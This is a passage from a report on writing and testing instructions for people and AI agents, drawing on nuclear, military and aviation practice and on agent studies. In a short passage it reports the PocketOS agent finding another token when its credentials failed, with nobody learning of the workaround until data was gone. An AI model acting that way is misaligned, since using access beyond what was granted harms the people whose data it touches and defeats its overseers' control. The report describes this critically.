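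The lead agent also had no limit on effort, and early versions started as many as 50 subagents for a simple query. Anthropic added rules to the instructions, such as using one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls to find a simple fact, and two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each to make a comparison.

Subagents had little chance to clear up a misunderstanding, because the lead agent waited for each group to finish and could not steer them in the meantime. In such a system, the instruction has to explain what to do with a question that nobody can answer yet. For one of the subagents, it might have been:

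> Find out which types of computer chip were in short supply in 2025 and why. Another agent is covering 2021, so leave that year out. Use company reports and government statistics. Return a table with the type of chip, the cause of the shortage and the source. Make at most 15 searches. If you cannot tell whether something belongs to your task, leave it out and put the question at the top of your reply.

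The lead agent can then answer the question and start another search, or pass the question on to the user if its own instructions don't contain the answer.

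## How much should be prescribed, and when may the executor depart from it?

Anthropic's lead agent gave its subagents too little detail when it asked them to "research the semiconductor shortage". Instructions can also be too detailed. A technician who replaces the same strainer every week will soon stop reading a forty-step procedure for it, and an executor who follows every step may keep doing so after the situation has changed.

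### Skill, frequency and the cost of error

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises governments and operators on nuclear safety. Its *Good practices with respect to the development and use of nuclear power* (1998) starts from the idea that a plant relies on supervision, training and written procedures together. Managers deciding whether a task needs a procedure should therefore ask whether someone will supervise it closely, whether the workers' skills match its complexity, and what happens if they do it badly. Trained staff can check their tools or operate a few valves on a manifold without a procedure.

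If a task does need a procedure, its use can fall into one of three categories. The table simplifies the agency's example.

| | Continuous use | Reference use | Information use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Affects nuclear safety directly, is complex, or happens less than once a quarter | Short pieces of work that people can easily do from memory, where a mistake has no immediate consequences | Administration |
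| Where the text is | At the job | Within reach, but not necessarily in hand | Available as needed |
| How people use it | Read each step before doing it, in the written order | Read it before starting, then as often as necessary | Look things up |

The IAEA kept much the same division in a 2022 safety guide. The division is useful because workers know in advance whether they have to follow the text line by line. A delegator can make this clear by starting the instructions with a sentence such as "Do these steps in this order" or "Use this list to check your work when you finish."

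Plants commonly write for the least experienced qualified user, as the U.S. Department of Energy guide also advises, but giving more detail than that person needs has drawbacks. The IAEA warns that a detailed checklist draws attention to individual steps and away from the task as a whole, and tends to reduce critical thinking. The agency suggests the STAR habit (stop, think, act, review) as a partial remedy.

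Detailed instructions also take work to keep correct. The agency estimates that a plant with 4,000 to 6,000 procedures may process 200 to 300 changes a month, each taking 10 to 12 hours. That adds up to 2,000 to 3,600 hours a month, or the work of 12 to 21 full-time staff.

HPOG's *Best Practice in Procedure Formatting* (2021), from an oil and gas group that works on human performance, adds that a highly variable task may need less detail. Information may help workers more than fixed steps when they have to make immediate decisions in changing conditions. Similarly, nuclear plant operators have detailed procedures for the accidents that engineers have analysed, but once the core is damaged or about to be, they turn to guidelines that leave more room for choice. Although errors can do more harm at that point, the guidelines are looser because nobody can predict what state the plant will be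 in.

A technician who has changed a strainer fifty times remembers which valve sticks. Unless the harness saves notes from earlier sessions, an AI agent starts its fiftieth run with no more information about the site than it had on its first. A delegator can shorten a routine instruction for an experienced person, but should keep the local facts in for an agent. The agent may not need the general method, since a capable model can already copy a database without being told how.

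### One best way, or a resource for skilled people?

*Working to rule, or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) reviews research published since 1986 on workplace safety rules and finds two opposing views. In the first, rules are fixed limits that experts impose from above, and breaking them is bad behaviour that managers should suppress. In the second, rules are local and changeable, and competence is largely the ability to adapt them to varied real situations.

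The case for the first view is that executors may not recognize hazards that an expert would. The workers at Los Alamos could not tell from a bag of wheat litter that it might react with the waste. A chemist could have, and a rule lets workers act on the chemist's knowledge. Novices need such rules because they lack the experience to adapt. Written rules also let inspectors check the work and other teams predict what their colleagues will do.

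Much of the evidence for this view comes from accidents. In 1999, workers at a nuclear plant in Tokai, Japan, poured uranium into a tank with a bucket instead of moving it through pipes as the official rule required. A radiation accident followed, and the conclusion was that following the rule would have prevented it. But this evidence is selective, because investigators look for broken rules after an accident and seldom count the days when people broke the same rules and nothing happened.

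Supporters of the second view answer that no writer can foresee every situation. HPOG gives the example of an operator who finds both smoke and heavy vibration at a critical control panel, where the plant has a procedure for each problem but none for both together. If things go wrong, the operator may be blamed either for departing from the procedures or for following them too rigidly. Safety specialists call the written method "work as imagined" and the real one "work as done". Staff who protest by "working to rule" exploit the gap between the two, since following every rule to the letter can bring a workplace almost to a halt.

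Departures are common, and most seem to do no harm. In research on aircrews, intentional non-compliance accounted for 45% of all errors and violations, but only 6% of those cases affected the flight.

In *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism*, Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues (2022) studied departures from the rules in a Dutch air force squadron of 55 people. Through twelve interviews, they identified 33 situations in which goals such as safety, productivity and obeying the rules conflicted. In 22 of them, staff had developed their own routine. For example, requesting land for an exercise took a lot of paperwork and at least two weeks, so staff put the necessary information on a single page.

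Ten of the 22 routines stayed within the rules and twelve broke one. Nineteen improved productivity. The researchers scored four as reducing risk and four as increasing it slightly. Three of the four that increased risk broke a rule. The squadron had tested only one routine for new risks and shared only one with other units. Seven of the twelve that broke a rule were invisible to the rest of the organisation.

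This is good evidence that skilled people improve on written rules, but weaker evidence that they do so safely. The researchers chose the squadron because they thought it was good at such routines, and they based their risk scores on what the people using the routines told them. A rare but serious danger might never come up in twelve interviews. The secrecy worries supporters of both views, because a hidden departure cannot improve the rule and nobody can tell whether it was an expert's improvement or a mistake.

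Hale and Borys propose combining the two views by making monitoring and adapting rules a central part of managing them. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues suggest letting operators knowingly depart from the rules, provided they explain the departure to colleagues and supervisors and review the result afterwards.

AI agents also work around obstacles to finish a job, as the squadron did. When the PocketOS agent's credentials failed, it found another token. It had less local knowledge than a member of the squadron, and nobody knew about its workaround until the data was gone. An agent should therefore usually report a departure from its instructions before making it.

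### Commander's intent

Armies have had to plan for departures from orders because they cannot fully predict what the enemy will do. In the nineteenth century the German army developed *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-oriented command, in which officers gave subordinates a goal and expected them to use their own judgement when circumstances changed. It depended on trust and on commanders knowing their subordinates well. The US Army adopted part of the idea in its 1982 operations manual as "commander's intent". The 1993 edition described this as a concise statement of the purpose and desired end state, which officers two levels down must understand. It is meant to guide them when the plan no longer applies.

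Intent statements tend to accumulate instructions on how to carry out the task. The longest in a collection of 97 was 484 words. One brigade commander wrote a long statement that told each unit where to go and what to attack, so a blocked unit could no longer satisfy it. When a battalion commander later asked what mattered, the answer took three sentences and explained that his task came first because another unit could not get through if he failed. Dotterer's *Commander's Intent* describes the same tendency in smaller units, where observers often saw the distinction between the intent and the plan become unclear.

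Prescribing too little method also causes trouble. In the 1956 Sinai campaign, the Israeli general Moshe Dayan gave his brigades a target, a direction and a deadline of 48 hours. He did not tell them how to coordinate, and on one occasion a brigade watched while two others fought for an objective.

Lawrence Shattuck tested how well commanders convey their intent to subordinates in four US Army battalions, each with a battalion commander and four company commanders. The battalion commanders wrote orders for a simulated defence, including a statement of intent, and the company commanders based their own orders on these. Shattuck then prepared two surprises for each battalion. In one, the companies could not complete their task but could still achieve the battalion's larger goal. In the other, they finished easily and had to decide what to do next. Each battalion commander described what he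 expected his company commanders to do, and they separately described what they would do.

This gave 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 decisions. The battalion commanders judged that 17 of them (53%) matched their intent. Three of the 17 matched by luck, because the company commander had misread the information. In another three, the action was substantially different, but the battalion commander accepted it because the company commander was thinking along the right lines. Without these six, the figure is 11 of 32, or 34%.

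Both percentages are correct, but they measure different things. Under the subset test from the start of the report, an action is a good result if the delegator accepts it, even if he would have done something else. Counting those three, 14 of the 32 decisions (44%) were acceptable and not merely lucky. The sample is also small. Even if the 32 decisions had been independent, the 34% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 52%. The real uncertainty is wider because each officer made two decisions and each battalion shared one order. Every group also had an intent statement, so the study cannot show how much the statements helped.

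The reasons for the mismatches may be more useful than the rate. Company commanders who matched their superior's intent referred back to the written statement and acknowledged the need to coordinate with neighbouring units. Those who did not match it generally did not mention the statement. Some stuck to their assigned task even when a nearby event endangered the larger goal, and in some pairs the two officers understood a term such as "delay" differently. How long the officers had served together, which ranged from one week to 21 months, made no visible difference.

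This suggests that the writer of a task specification should state the task's purpose in a sentence or two, separately from the steps, and tell the executor when to return to it. For example, an agent clearing a server might receive these instructions: "The purpose is to make room for the 06:00 backup. IF a step fails or the server differs from this description, THEN read this purpose again and propose a new step to me. Other teams use this server, so do not stop any program without asking them."

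### Writing the departure into the rule

A delegator can also specify when the executor may depart from the text. American nuclear plants have had such a rule since 1983, in paragraphs (x) and (y) of the federal regulation 10 CFR 50.54. A parallel rule for plants licensed under a newer part of the regulations, in eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, has the same conditions. The plant may depart from its licence or technical specifications if:

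1. there is an emergency;
2. the action is reasonable and immediately needed to protect public health and safety;
3. no action within the rules that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent.

At a minimum, a licensed senior operator must approve the action before anyone takes it. After a plant has shut down permanently and its fuel has been removed from the reactor, a certified fuel handler may approve it instead.

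The third condition is well chosen because it is met if operators see no solution within the rules at that moment. Having to prove that none exists could take hours. The rule covers danger to the public but not, for example, a wish to save the owner's equipment.

Even this careful text was ambiguous. Paragraph (y) says departures "shall be approved, as a minimum, by a licensed senior operator", which could mean that a licensed senior operator must always agree, or that this is the lowest rank that may decide. In 2004 staff at the regulator, the NRC, approved an industry template in which even a site's highest-ranking official needed a senior operator's approval. Some people in the industry asked whether this contradicted the NRC's earlier position. The NRC explained in its draft notice *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008)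 that the phrase sets the lowest rank. If a more senior official is available, the decision passes to that person, who needs neither a licence nor a senior operator's agreement. Plants could still choose to require approval from both. The wording "A licensed senior operator or anyone above that rank may approve the departure" would have avoided the ambiguity.

An agent can have a similar clause, with the permitted departures named in advance:

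> Follow these steps in order. IF the next step would delete or expose customer data AND no other step here prevents that, THEN do not do the step. Call the duty engineer, who may approve a different action. IF the engineer does not answer within two minutes, THEN pause the copying job and keep calling. Do not take any other action without approval.

Pausing is the only action the agent may take alone, because the engineer can easily reverse it. Some authorisations should have no such clause. If conditions change so that a permit to work no longer fits the job, the workers should stop and get a new permit.

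### What the AI laboratories ask of their models

An AI agent also comes with general rules of interpretation from its developer. In January 2026, Anthropic published its current style of constitution for Claude, a long document on the model's intended character and behaviour. OpenAI publishes a counterpart, the Model Spec, which it revises often. The version described here is from December 2025.

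Anthropic's position is closer to the second view of rules. It acknowledges that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but it generally prefers to cultivate judgement because rules cannot anticipate every situation. It still keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions for the gravest harms.

| Question | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
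| How literally should the model read a request? | Neither too literally nor too liberally | Follow the spirit as well as the letter, using intent and context |
| What about wishes the user has not stated? | Respect implicit standards, such as keeping to the programming language already in use | Infer them from context, but do not pursue goals of its own |
| What about side effects? | Take special care before destructive actions | Limit unwanted side effects and tell the user about them |
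| When should it ask? | When a request is genuinely ambiguous; on long tasks, look for ways to keep working, but consider pausing before a destructive step | When a wrong assumption would cost more than the question; otherwise usually try, and state the assumptions |

In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks Claude to fix a bug, and Claude notices others. Claude should point them out because the user wants working code, but it need not fix them, since the user asked for only one change. A delegator who wants every bug fixed, or only a diagnosis, still has to say so in the instructions.

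These documents describe how the companies want agents to behave, but agents can fall short. For example, the agents that Ji and colleagues tested were barely more cautious when a mistake could damage a live system.

### When more text hurts

Writers who have seen an instruction fail tend to add another line. *Regulatory Overload* (Hale, Borys and Adams, 2011) cites studies of nuclear and railway organisations in which having so many rules made them less effective. Checklists in aviation and medicine have also grown after successive accidents, and the extra length makes violations more likely.

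Daniel Jaroslawicz and colleagues measured the effect in language models in 2025 with a test called IFScale. A model had to write a business report while following up to 500 instructions, each of which was to include a particular word. The best of 20 models followed 68% of the instructions when given all 500, leaving out about 160 words. Some models were almost perfect up to around 150 instructions and then declined, while others got steadily worse from the start. Models also tended to follow earlier instructions more often than later ones.

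Those models are now old, and current ones may handle far more. Including a word is also much simpler than obeying a safety limit. But an executor that is highly reliable on each instruction can still often miss at least one when there are many. If it follows each of *n* independent instructions with probability *p*, the chance that it follows all of them is *pⁿ*. At 99% each, that is 82% for 20 instructions and 37% for 100.

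Extra text can also cause problems when the agent follows it. Many software projects contain a file called AGENTS.md, with standing instructions for coding agents. In 2026 Thibaud Gloaguen and colleagues gave agents real programming tasks with and without such files. Files written by a language model lowered the success rate by about 3% on average, and files written by the developers raised it by about 4%. Both kinds made the work more expensive, the model-written ones by more than 20%.

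The agents mostly obeyed the files, running more tests and reading more of the project, but much of this extra work was unnecessary for the task. The generated files also repeated the project's documentation, and they became useful when the researchers removed that documentation. The differences in success are small, and a file that prevents one disastrous deletion could be worth a higher bill on every other task. Still, the results support applying the subset test to each line by asking whether a competent agent would do something unacceptable without it.

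### Steps, or an outcome with limits?

The choice between prescribing a method and prescribing a result depends on who is more likely to be wrong about the method, the writer or the executor. Let *w* be the chance that an executor who is free to choose will pick a harmful method, and *B* the harm it would do. Let *u* be the chance that the written steps will be wrong for the situation the executor meets and that the executor will follow them anyway, and *F* the resulting harm. Prescribe the steps when:

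w × B > u × F

Otherwise, state the outcome, the test of completion and the limits, and leave the method open.

Suppose a newcomer working without written steps has a 2% chance of loosening the strainer's cover under pressure, while the steps have a 0.1% chance of being wrong in an equally harmful way. Following the steps is then 20 times safer. But if an agent has to find out why a website is slow, the writer does not know the cause, so fixed steps may well fail to find it. If the agent can only read files, a poor choice of method wastes a little time. "Find the cause. Do not change anything" is therefore a better instruction than a list of files to open in order.

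The comparison works best when made separately for each part of a job. The agent may search for the cause however it likes, but if the repair involves deleting a database, the deletion should have exact steps and a hold point. Even when several methods would be equally good, steps are also worth prescribing if other people need to know what the executor will do, as Dayan's brigades did.

This rule is hard to apply when the operator finds smoke and vibration together. Suppose the fire procedure is to cut power to the control panel at once, and the vibration procedure is to use the panel to slow the compressor over five minutes, because a sudden stop can damage its bearings. The operator cannot do both. A frightened person who has never seen this before may choose badly, so *w* is high. But each procedure was written for one fault alone, so *u* is high too, and nobody has the data to compare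 *w* and *u*.

The writer can at least rank the outcomes and prescribe the actions that are right in either case:

> IF two procedures conflict, THEN protect people first, stop the fire from spreading second, and protect the compressor last. Sound the alarm and send everyone out of the compressor room. The shift supervisor decides whether to cut the power. IF you cannot reach the supervisor within 30 seconds, THEN cut the power from outside the room.

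This works only if a sudden stop endangers nothing but the compressor. If the bearings could break apart and release gas, cutting the power might be the more dangerous choice, and an operator with 30 seconds cannot work out which is safer. The engineers have to settle it beforehand, or install a way to slow the compressor that does not depend on the panel.

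## How is an instruction tested before the work begins?

Engineers who rehearse the smoke and vibration procedures together will find the conflict before an operator has to resolve it in 30 seconds. Rehearsals also expose unclear wording, which writers tend to miss because they already know what they meant.

### Why authors misjudge their own text

In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, a doctoral student at Stanford University, asked people to tap the rhythm of familiar songs while listeners tried to name them. The tappers predicted that listeners would get about half right. The listeners, who heard only the taps and not the tune in the tappers' heads, named 3 songs out of 120, or 2.5%.

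Speakers overestimate how well listeners understand their sentences, but usually by less, because sentences convey more than knocks. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (Keysar and Henly, 2002), people read out ambiguous sentences, such as "Angela killed the man with the gun", while trying to convey one particular meaning. According to the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, the 40 speakers thought they had succeeded 72% of the time. Their listeners understood 61% of the sentences and were just as confident when they were wrong. The speakers also knew that every sentence was ambiguous, whereas someone writing a procedure often doesn't know when a sentence is.

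Another 37 people, who knew the intended meanings, heard recordings of the speakers. They guessed that listeners had understood 56% of the time, slightly below the true figure. A colleague who knows what the author wants but didn't write the text may therefore judge its clarity more accurately than the author can.

In a study of 327 students, Petrasch and Jucks (2026, *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*) found that bystanders can credit a listener with knowledge it doesn't have. In one scenario, a student follows a chatbot's advice to go to the cafeteria, finds it closed, and tells the chatbot in a neutral voice, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria." Nobody has told the chatbot that the cafeteria is closed. Participants expected it to detect sarcasm in 36% of such cases, compared with 1% when its advice had been right. The experiment had no human listener,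 so people may make this mistake equally often with each other. But a delegator could easily expect an agent to know about events outside the conversation.

Asking "Is that clear?" doesn't help much. In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022), 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers exchanged phrases that each had four possible meanings. In 61% of exchanges, speaker and listener both believed the message had got through, and in 48% of those exchanges they were both wrong. The listeners could not ask questions. Questions might have revealed some of the errors, but a listener who feels sure has little reason to ask them.

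### Verification and validation

Nuclear plants test procedures in two ways. *Developing an Emergency Procedures Writers' Guide* defines verification as checking that a procedure is technically correct and follows the writers' guide. Validation checks that the intended users can do the work with the procedure.

For the step "Open drain D-3", an engineer verifies from the plant drawings that D-3 drains strainer S-3. A technician validates the step by going to the drain, and may find that it is behind a locked gate. A step can pass one check and fail the other. The workers at Los Alamos had no trouble using their procedure, but it specified the wrong absorbent, which only verification by a chemist would have caught.

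### From the desk to the simulator

The easiest test is a desk review, in which someone compares the text with drawings, limits and writing rules. *Checklist for Evaluating Emergency Procedures Used in Nuclear Power Plants* (Brune and Weinstein, 1981) contains 46 questions for inspectors, based on 890 reports of operator errors. Inspectors can answer 38 of them at a desk, some by counting. For example, they check that steps average no more than 1.5 actions and that at least 90% of steps identify the exact action, equipment and numerical limits.

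The other eight questions need an operator at the equipment. Six of them have the top rating for their likely effect on errors, compared with 10 of the 38 desk questions. An organisation that stops at a desk review therefore skips six of the 16 top-rated questions.

Having a second person read the instruction takes a little more effort. Matzen (2009), in *Recommendations for Reducing Ambiguity in Written Procedures*, proposed that at least one person who did not write the text, ideally someone who will use it, should look for any part with two readings. The reader and the writer may each see only one meaning, and a different one, so Matzen also suggested that readers write down each instruction in different words for the writer to compare. ABS Group's *Confusing/Complex/Difficult to Use* describes a misunderstanding that this would probably have caught. The writer wanted pieces 10 feet long,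 but the worker cut ten pieces, each a foot long.

Matzen's last check comes from language research. Readers see a sentence one word at a time and press a button for the next word. They slow down where the text is confusing or contradicts what they expected, so unusually long pauses point to sentences that need rewriting. But a reader who is confident in the wrong meaning may not slow down, so Matzen put this test after the review by other readers. She expected it to be highly effective but did not report a trial on real procedures.

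In a walk-through, someone goes to the equipment and acts out each step without operating anything. Brune and Weinstein's inspectors watch an experienced operator and note any critical action missing from the text. They also check that the labels match the text, that the operator can find every gauge, and that there is enough time for urgent steps. ABS Group recommends having the newest employee do the walk-through, without coaching. An expert reveals a gap by filling it from memory and a newcomer by getting stuck, so it is worth trying both for a dangerous procedure.

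A simulator can show how the plant will respond to an action, which a walk-through can't, because its gauges move and its alarms sound while the crew works under time pressure. But it is the most expensive method, and it covers only the faults its programmers built in. The methods work best together. After finding labels that did not match the control panels at one plant in 1988, the NRC wanted the plant to repeat its discussions and walk-throughs of the emergency procedures, and to validate the procedures again when its own simulator was ready.

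### What inspectors found at 29 nuclear plants

After Three Mile Island, American nuclear plants had to rewrite their emergency procedures. At first, the NRC checked whether plants were rewriting them as promised. In early 1988, it began checking whether the procedures were technically adequate and usable.

In 1989 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its findings from 29 plants in NUREG-1358. According to the summary in *Developing an Emergency Procedures Writers' Guide*, some plants had verified and validated their procedures badly, and others had skipped these checks. Inspectors also found that some staff had written their writers' guides after the procedures the guides were meant to govern, or with little input from the people who would use the procedures. Staff did not always make sure that photocopies of the procedures were readable and complete.

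In a notice about inspections between October 1988 and September 1991, the NRC (1992) reported that some plants had improved, but that most inspections still raised technical concerns. Some procedures required readings or actions for which the plant had no suitable instruments. Others relied on equipment that operators could not reach, or on actions that accident conditions would make impossible. A desk review of "Open valve V-40 by hand" can miss that the room might be full of steam when an operator needs to go in, so somebody has to check for this during a walk-through.

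Managers at the Advanced Test Reactor, a government research reactor in Idaho, wanted to avoid these mistakes when they rewrote their emergency procedures. They formed a team of operators, trainers, procedure writers, reactor safety staff and human factors specialists. The team drafted a writers' guide, used it to write the procedures, tested the procedures, and then finalised the guide.

This order let the team find faults in the guide by using it. The procedure writers struggled to apply its general examples, so the team replaced them with examples from the reactor. Operators discussed the drafts every month and asked for IF and THEN to go on separate lines. The two-column format sometimes left the right-hand column empty for several pages. The team allowed a single column there, with a note before and after so the change would not confuse anyone.

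The people who did this work also wrote the account of it, and they give no error rates from before or after. Their account is good evidence that testing improves a writers' guide, but it doesn't show how much safer the reactor became.

### Read-back and the back-brief

A read-back tests whether the particular person or AI agent doing the work has understood the instruction on the day, whereas the tests above examine the text in advance. In aviation, a read-back usually means repeating the important words. For example, when a controller clears a pilot to descend to 5,000 feet, the pilot repeats the altitude and the controller listens for a mistake.

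Repeating an instruction back works well for names and numbers, which people often mishear. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* describes how Y. Bassok spelled his surname for a travel agent. She said "OK" and sent him a ticket for Y. Bass, presumably because she thought the last two letters were him saying "OK". He would have caught the error if she had read the name back.

A neighbour can repeat "Give the cats a tablet soon after they eat" perfectly and still choose the wrong box. If the neighbour instead explains what they plan to do, an answer such as "At about seven I'll give each cat one of the white tablets" reveals two mistakes at once.

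The US Army uses two kinds of restatement. Subordinate leaders give a confirmation brief immediately after receiving an order, explaining the commander's intent, their own tasks and how these fit with other units' work. They give a back-brief after they have had time to plan, to explain how they intend to carry out the mission. The back-brief can expose a poor plan even when the leader has understood the order correctly. A commander can also use it to ask about a surprise like the ones Shattuck gave his company commanders, such as "What will you do if the unit on your left has to retreat?"

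For the agent that has to delete an old database, a good restatement might be:

> I will delete the "orders" database from server db-03, because the website now uses the copy on db-07. I have just checked both copies, and each has 48 tables. I cannot undo the deletion. I will leave the other four databases on db-03 alone. Your instruction does not mention the backups of "orders", so I will keep them. If the website is still connected to db-03 when I start, I will stop and call you.

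This covers the purpose, the exact target, the irreversible step, what will stay untouched, a gap in the instruction and the condition for stopping. The most useful details are those not in the instruction, such as the four other databases, because the agent had to look at the server to find them.

A restatement can also reveal that the delegator forgot to mention a ban. In the earlier chain of agents, agent C had no reason to ask about "billing-live". But if it had replied "I will delete inactive customers from billing-test and billing-live", and the reply had reached the manager, the manager could have stopped it. This works only if the executor waits for an answer and the delegator reads the restatement properly.

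### Plans, dry runs and competing interpretations

An AI agent can give the same kind of restatement in the form of a plan. The request might be: "Before you change anything, list every object you will change, every choice you made that my instruction left open, and the first step you cannot undo. Then wait for my approval." Asking only for "assumptions" is weaker because an agent can't list an assumption it hasn't noticed, but a list of the exact files it will change can still expose one.

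The agent may later depart from its plan, so for dangerous steps the harness should compare each command with the approved list and block any that isn't on it.

A dry run goes further than a plan because it uses the actual commands. The software reports what each command would do without doing it. If the instruction is "Delete last week's backups", the dry run might list seven files with their dates, and the administrator can see that one belongs to the wrong week. But a dry run can't show what happens if a copying job fails halfway, since nothing is copied. To see that, the delegator needs a test copy of the system, which serves the same purpose as a plant simulator. The copy must have no working connection to real customers or live data.

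A delegator can also collect several interpretations before choosing one. ClarifyGPT, a system built by Fangwen Mu and colleagues in 2023, applies this principle to requests for computer programs. A language model writes several programs from one request, and the system runs them on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, the system treats the request as ambiguous, and the model compares the programs to work out what to ask the user.

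Given the request "Return the three largest numbers in the list" and the list 5, 5, 4, 3, one program might return 5, 5, 4 and another 5, 4, 3, so it helps to ask whether repeated numbers count separately. When ten people answered such questions in a trial, GPT-4's success rate on a set of short programming problems rose from about 71% to 81%.

The same method works for other tasks if each interpretation is a plan. A delegator could give an instruction to five separate agent sessions that cannot change anything, then compare the objects and actions in their plans. Like the repeated runs that Pu and colleagues used, this gives a rough picture of R, the set of reasonable courses of action, but before any work begins. The plans will also agree if all five sessions misread the instruction in the same way. Using models from different companies may help. Comparing the plans with what the delegator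 wants also helps, because sampling cannot reveal what the delegator wants.

### Why one correct run is not enough

An agent that passes a trial once may fail it the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

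The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. These five models averaged 85.8%. Small differences between models also grew on this measure: Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts (91.2% compared with 97.8%) but 29.4 points behind on all 16 (63.0% compared with 92.4%).

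If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The top models did better than that because their errors were concentrated in certain questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the rest came from questions it got right on some attempts.

A tester therefore needs to vary the task as well as repeat it. In most groups where one of the top 12 models made any mistake, it erred on only one variant and answered the other three correctly every time. An agent that archives three test databases correctly could likewise fail on a fourth whose name contains a space.

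These percentages don't predict how often agents misread instructions, because the models had no tools, Kelly and colleagues had selected questions that at least one model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misinterpreting images. But AM-Bench found a similar gap with agents, which succeeded at least once far more often than they succeeded all three times.

A tester needs 299 independent trials for a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a failure that occurs in 1% of runs, by the same calculation as for Matzen's survey of technicians. An agent can do 299 dry runs overnight, but no plant could put a crew through that many simulator sessions. Where even a 1% failure rate would be unacceptable, money is better spent on a hold point or a restricted token than on more trials.

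### Keeping track of revisions

A test result applies only to the version tested. The NRC included poor control of revisions among the weaknesses it reported in 1992. According to Brune and Weinstein's checklist, every page should show the procedure's number or title, issue date, revision number and page number. A temporary procedure should also show when it expires, so that a short-term workaround doesn't become the normal method.

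Some changes require repeating only some of the tests. If the plant replaces drain D-3 with a new drain D-5, an engineer has to check the drawings and a technician has to walk to D-5, but a simulator trial would add little. The person who approves a change should write down which earlier tests it could affect and who will repeat them.

With AI agents, it is harder to guess which changes matter. In one group of spatial puzzles in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. There were 78 failed attempts on that variant and 11 on the other three combined. Because even a small edit can have a large effect, the delegator should keep the trial tasks and rerun them after any change to the instruction, the model or the harness.

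Old copies of the instruction must also be removed. A technician may have last year's procedure in a toolbox, and an agent that searches a shared folder may open "restart_v2" when the current file is "restart_v3". Requiring the revision number in the read-back helps the delegator spot an old version before the work starts.

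## Do structured instructions reduce errors?

A rehearsal or read-back can show whether one instruction works for one person or agent. Few researchers have counted mistakes in real work, so it is harder to establish whether numbered steps, checklists and controlled wording reduce errors in general. The table ranks the main kinds of evidence by how strongly each links an improvement to the structure of the text.

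| Rank | Evidence | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Experiments that present the same content in different forms | Answers on a test, and occasionally errors in a practical task | Understanding a text is only part of doing the job |
| 2 | Hospital studies of checklists and handovers | Deaths, complications and medical errors | Most compare two periods, and training often arrived with the checklist |
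| 3 | Experiments with AI agents | Tasks completed, or next steps chosen correctly | Old models, and few comparisons with and without the structure |
| 4 | Error rates used in nuclear risk analysis | The estimated chance of a mistake | Mostly expert judgement |

### Prose, tables and flowcharts

In 1973 the psychologists Patricia Wright and Fraser Reid compared four ways of presenting the same rules. The rules told imaginary space travellers which vehicle to take, depending on whether time was limited, whether money was limited and how far they were going. The conditions gave eight combinations. One version was official-sounding prose that used "unless" and "in which case" several times. The others were a list of short sentences, a table and a flowchart of yes-or-no questions.

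In Wright and Reid's study, people were slowest and made the most mistakes with prose. A table was quickest for easy problems, and a flowchart led to the fewest errors on hard ones. But the table and flowchart lost their advantage when people had to work from memory.

In a later experiment, people used procedures shown on a computer screen to diagnose a fault in an imaginary system. They were more accurate and carried out each step faster with a flowchart than with either of two prose layouts, although their total times did not differ significantly. Holland and Rose's *A Comparison of Prose and Algorithms for Presenting Complex Instructions* cites two more studies in which conditional instructions became very difficult to process as their structure grew more complex.

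These experiments isolate the effect of format well because everyone worked from the same rules. They support using a table for a decision like the compressor restart. But they didn't test people who were wearing gloves or hearing an alarm. A technician who reads the rule in one room and applies it in another has to work from memory, and a few short sentences may be better in that case.

### Simplified English

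Aviation has tested controlled wording more than any other industry. The International Civil Aviation Organization once described a case, which it called anecdotal, of a technician who read that a service bulletin "proscribed" a procedure, took this to mean "prescribed", and did what the bulletin had forbidden. AeroSafety World's *Simplifying the Technicalities* (2007) repeats the story as an example of the kind of error simpler English is meant to prevent.

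The first trials of Simplified English, as ASD's controlled language was then called, were encouraging. In 1995, Shubert and colleagues found that it improved comprehension of the more complex of two aircraft maintenance procedures. In *Simplified English for aircraft workcards* (1996), Chervak, Drury and Ouellette tested 175 working technicians on workcards, the instruction sheets that mechanics follow. The technicians understood the cards better in Simplified English, particularly when the cards were difficult or the readers were not native English speakers. A revised page layout had no effect.

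In two trials with only non-native readers, those who read Simplified English did somewhat better, but neither difference was statistically significant. Eckert (1997), in *The use of Simplified English to improve task comprehension*, tested 148 students, mechanics and instructors in Mexico. Stewart, in *Effect of AECMA simplified English on the comprehension of aircraft maintenance procedures*, tested 41 students from 21 countries at a technical school in Canada. Stewart's results suggested that weaker readers benefited more.

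Stewart's trial was too small to be conclusive. With about 20 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average reader of one text scored higher than about four in five readers of the other. It could have missed a smaller improvement that might still be useful on an aircraft.

*To What Extent Does Text Simplification Entail a More Optimized Comprehension* (Jahchan, Condamines and Cannesson, 2016) compared five trials of Simplified English from the 1990s. Only two found a significant overall gain, and in both the gain came from the hard workcards. None found a significant time saving.

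Nearly all of this evidence concerns comprehension. In an experiment closer to real work, Drury asked experienced and inexperienced people to do maintenance tasks on a small engine. They made fewer errors with Simplified English than with the original instructions, but more with a hybrid of the two. The benefit did not depend on experience or task difficulty. This is the most direct evidence that wording changes what people do. However, Jahchan and colleagues list a 1996 thesis by Chervak on "the performance of a maintenance procedure" among the trials with no significant benefit. If the thesis describes the same experiment, the two accounts conflict and the evidence is less secure.

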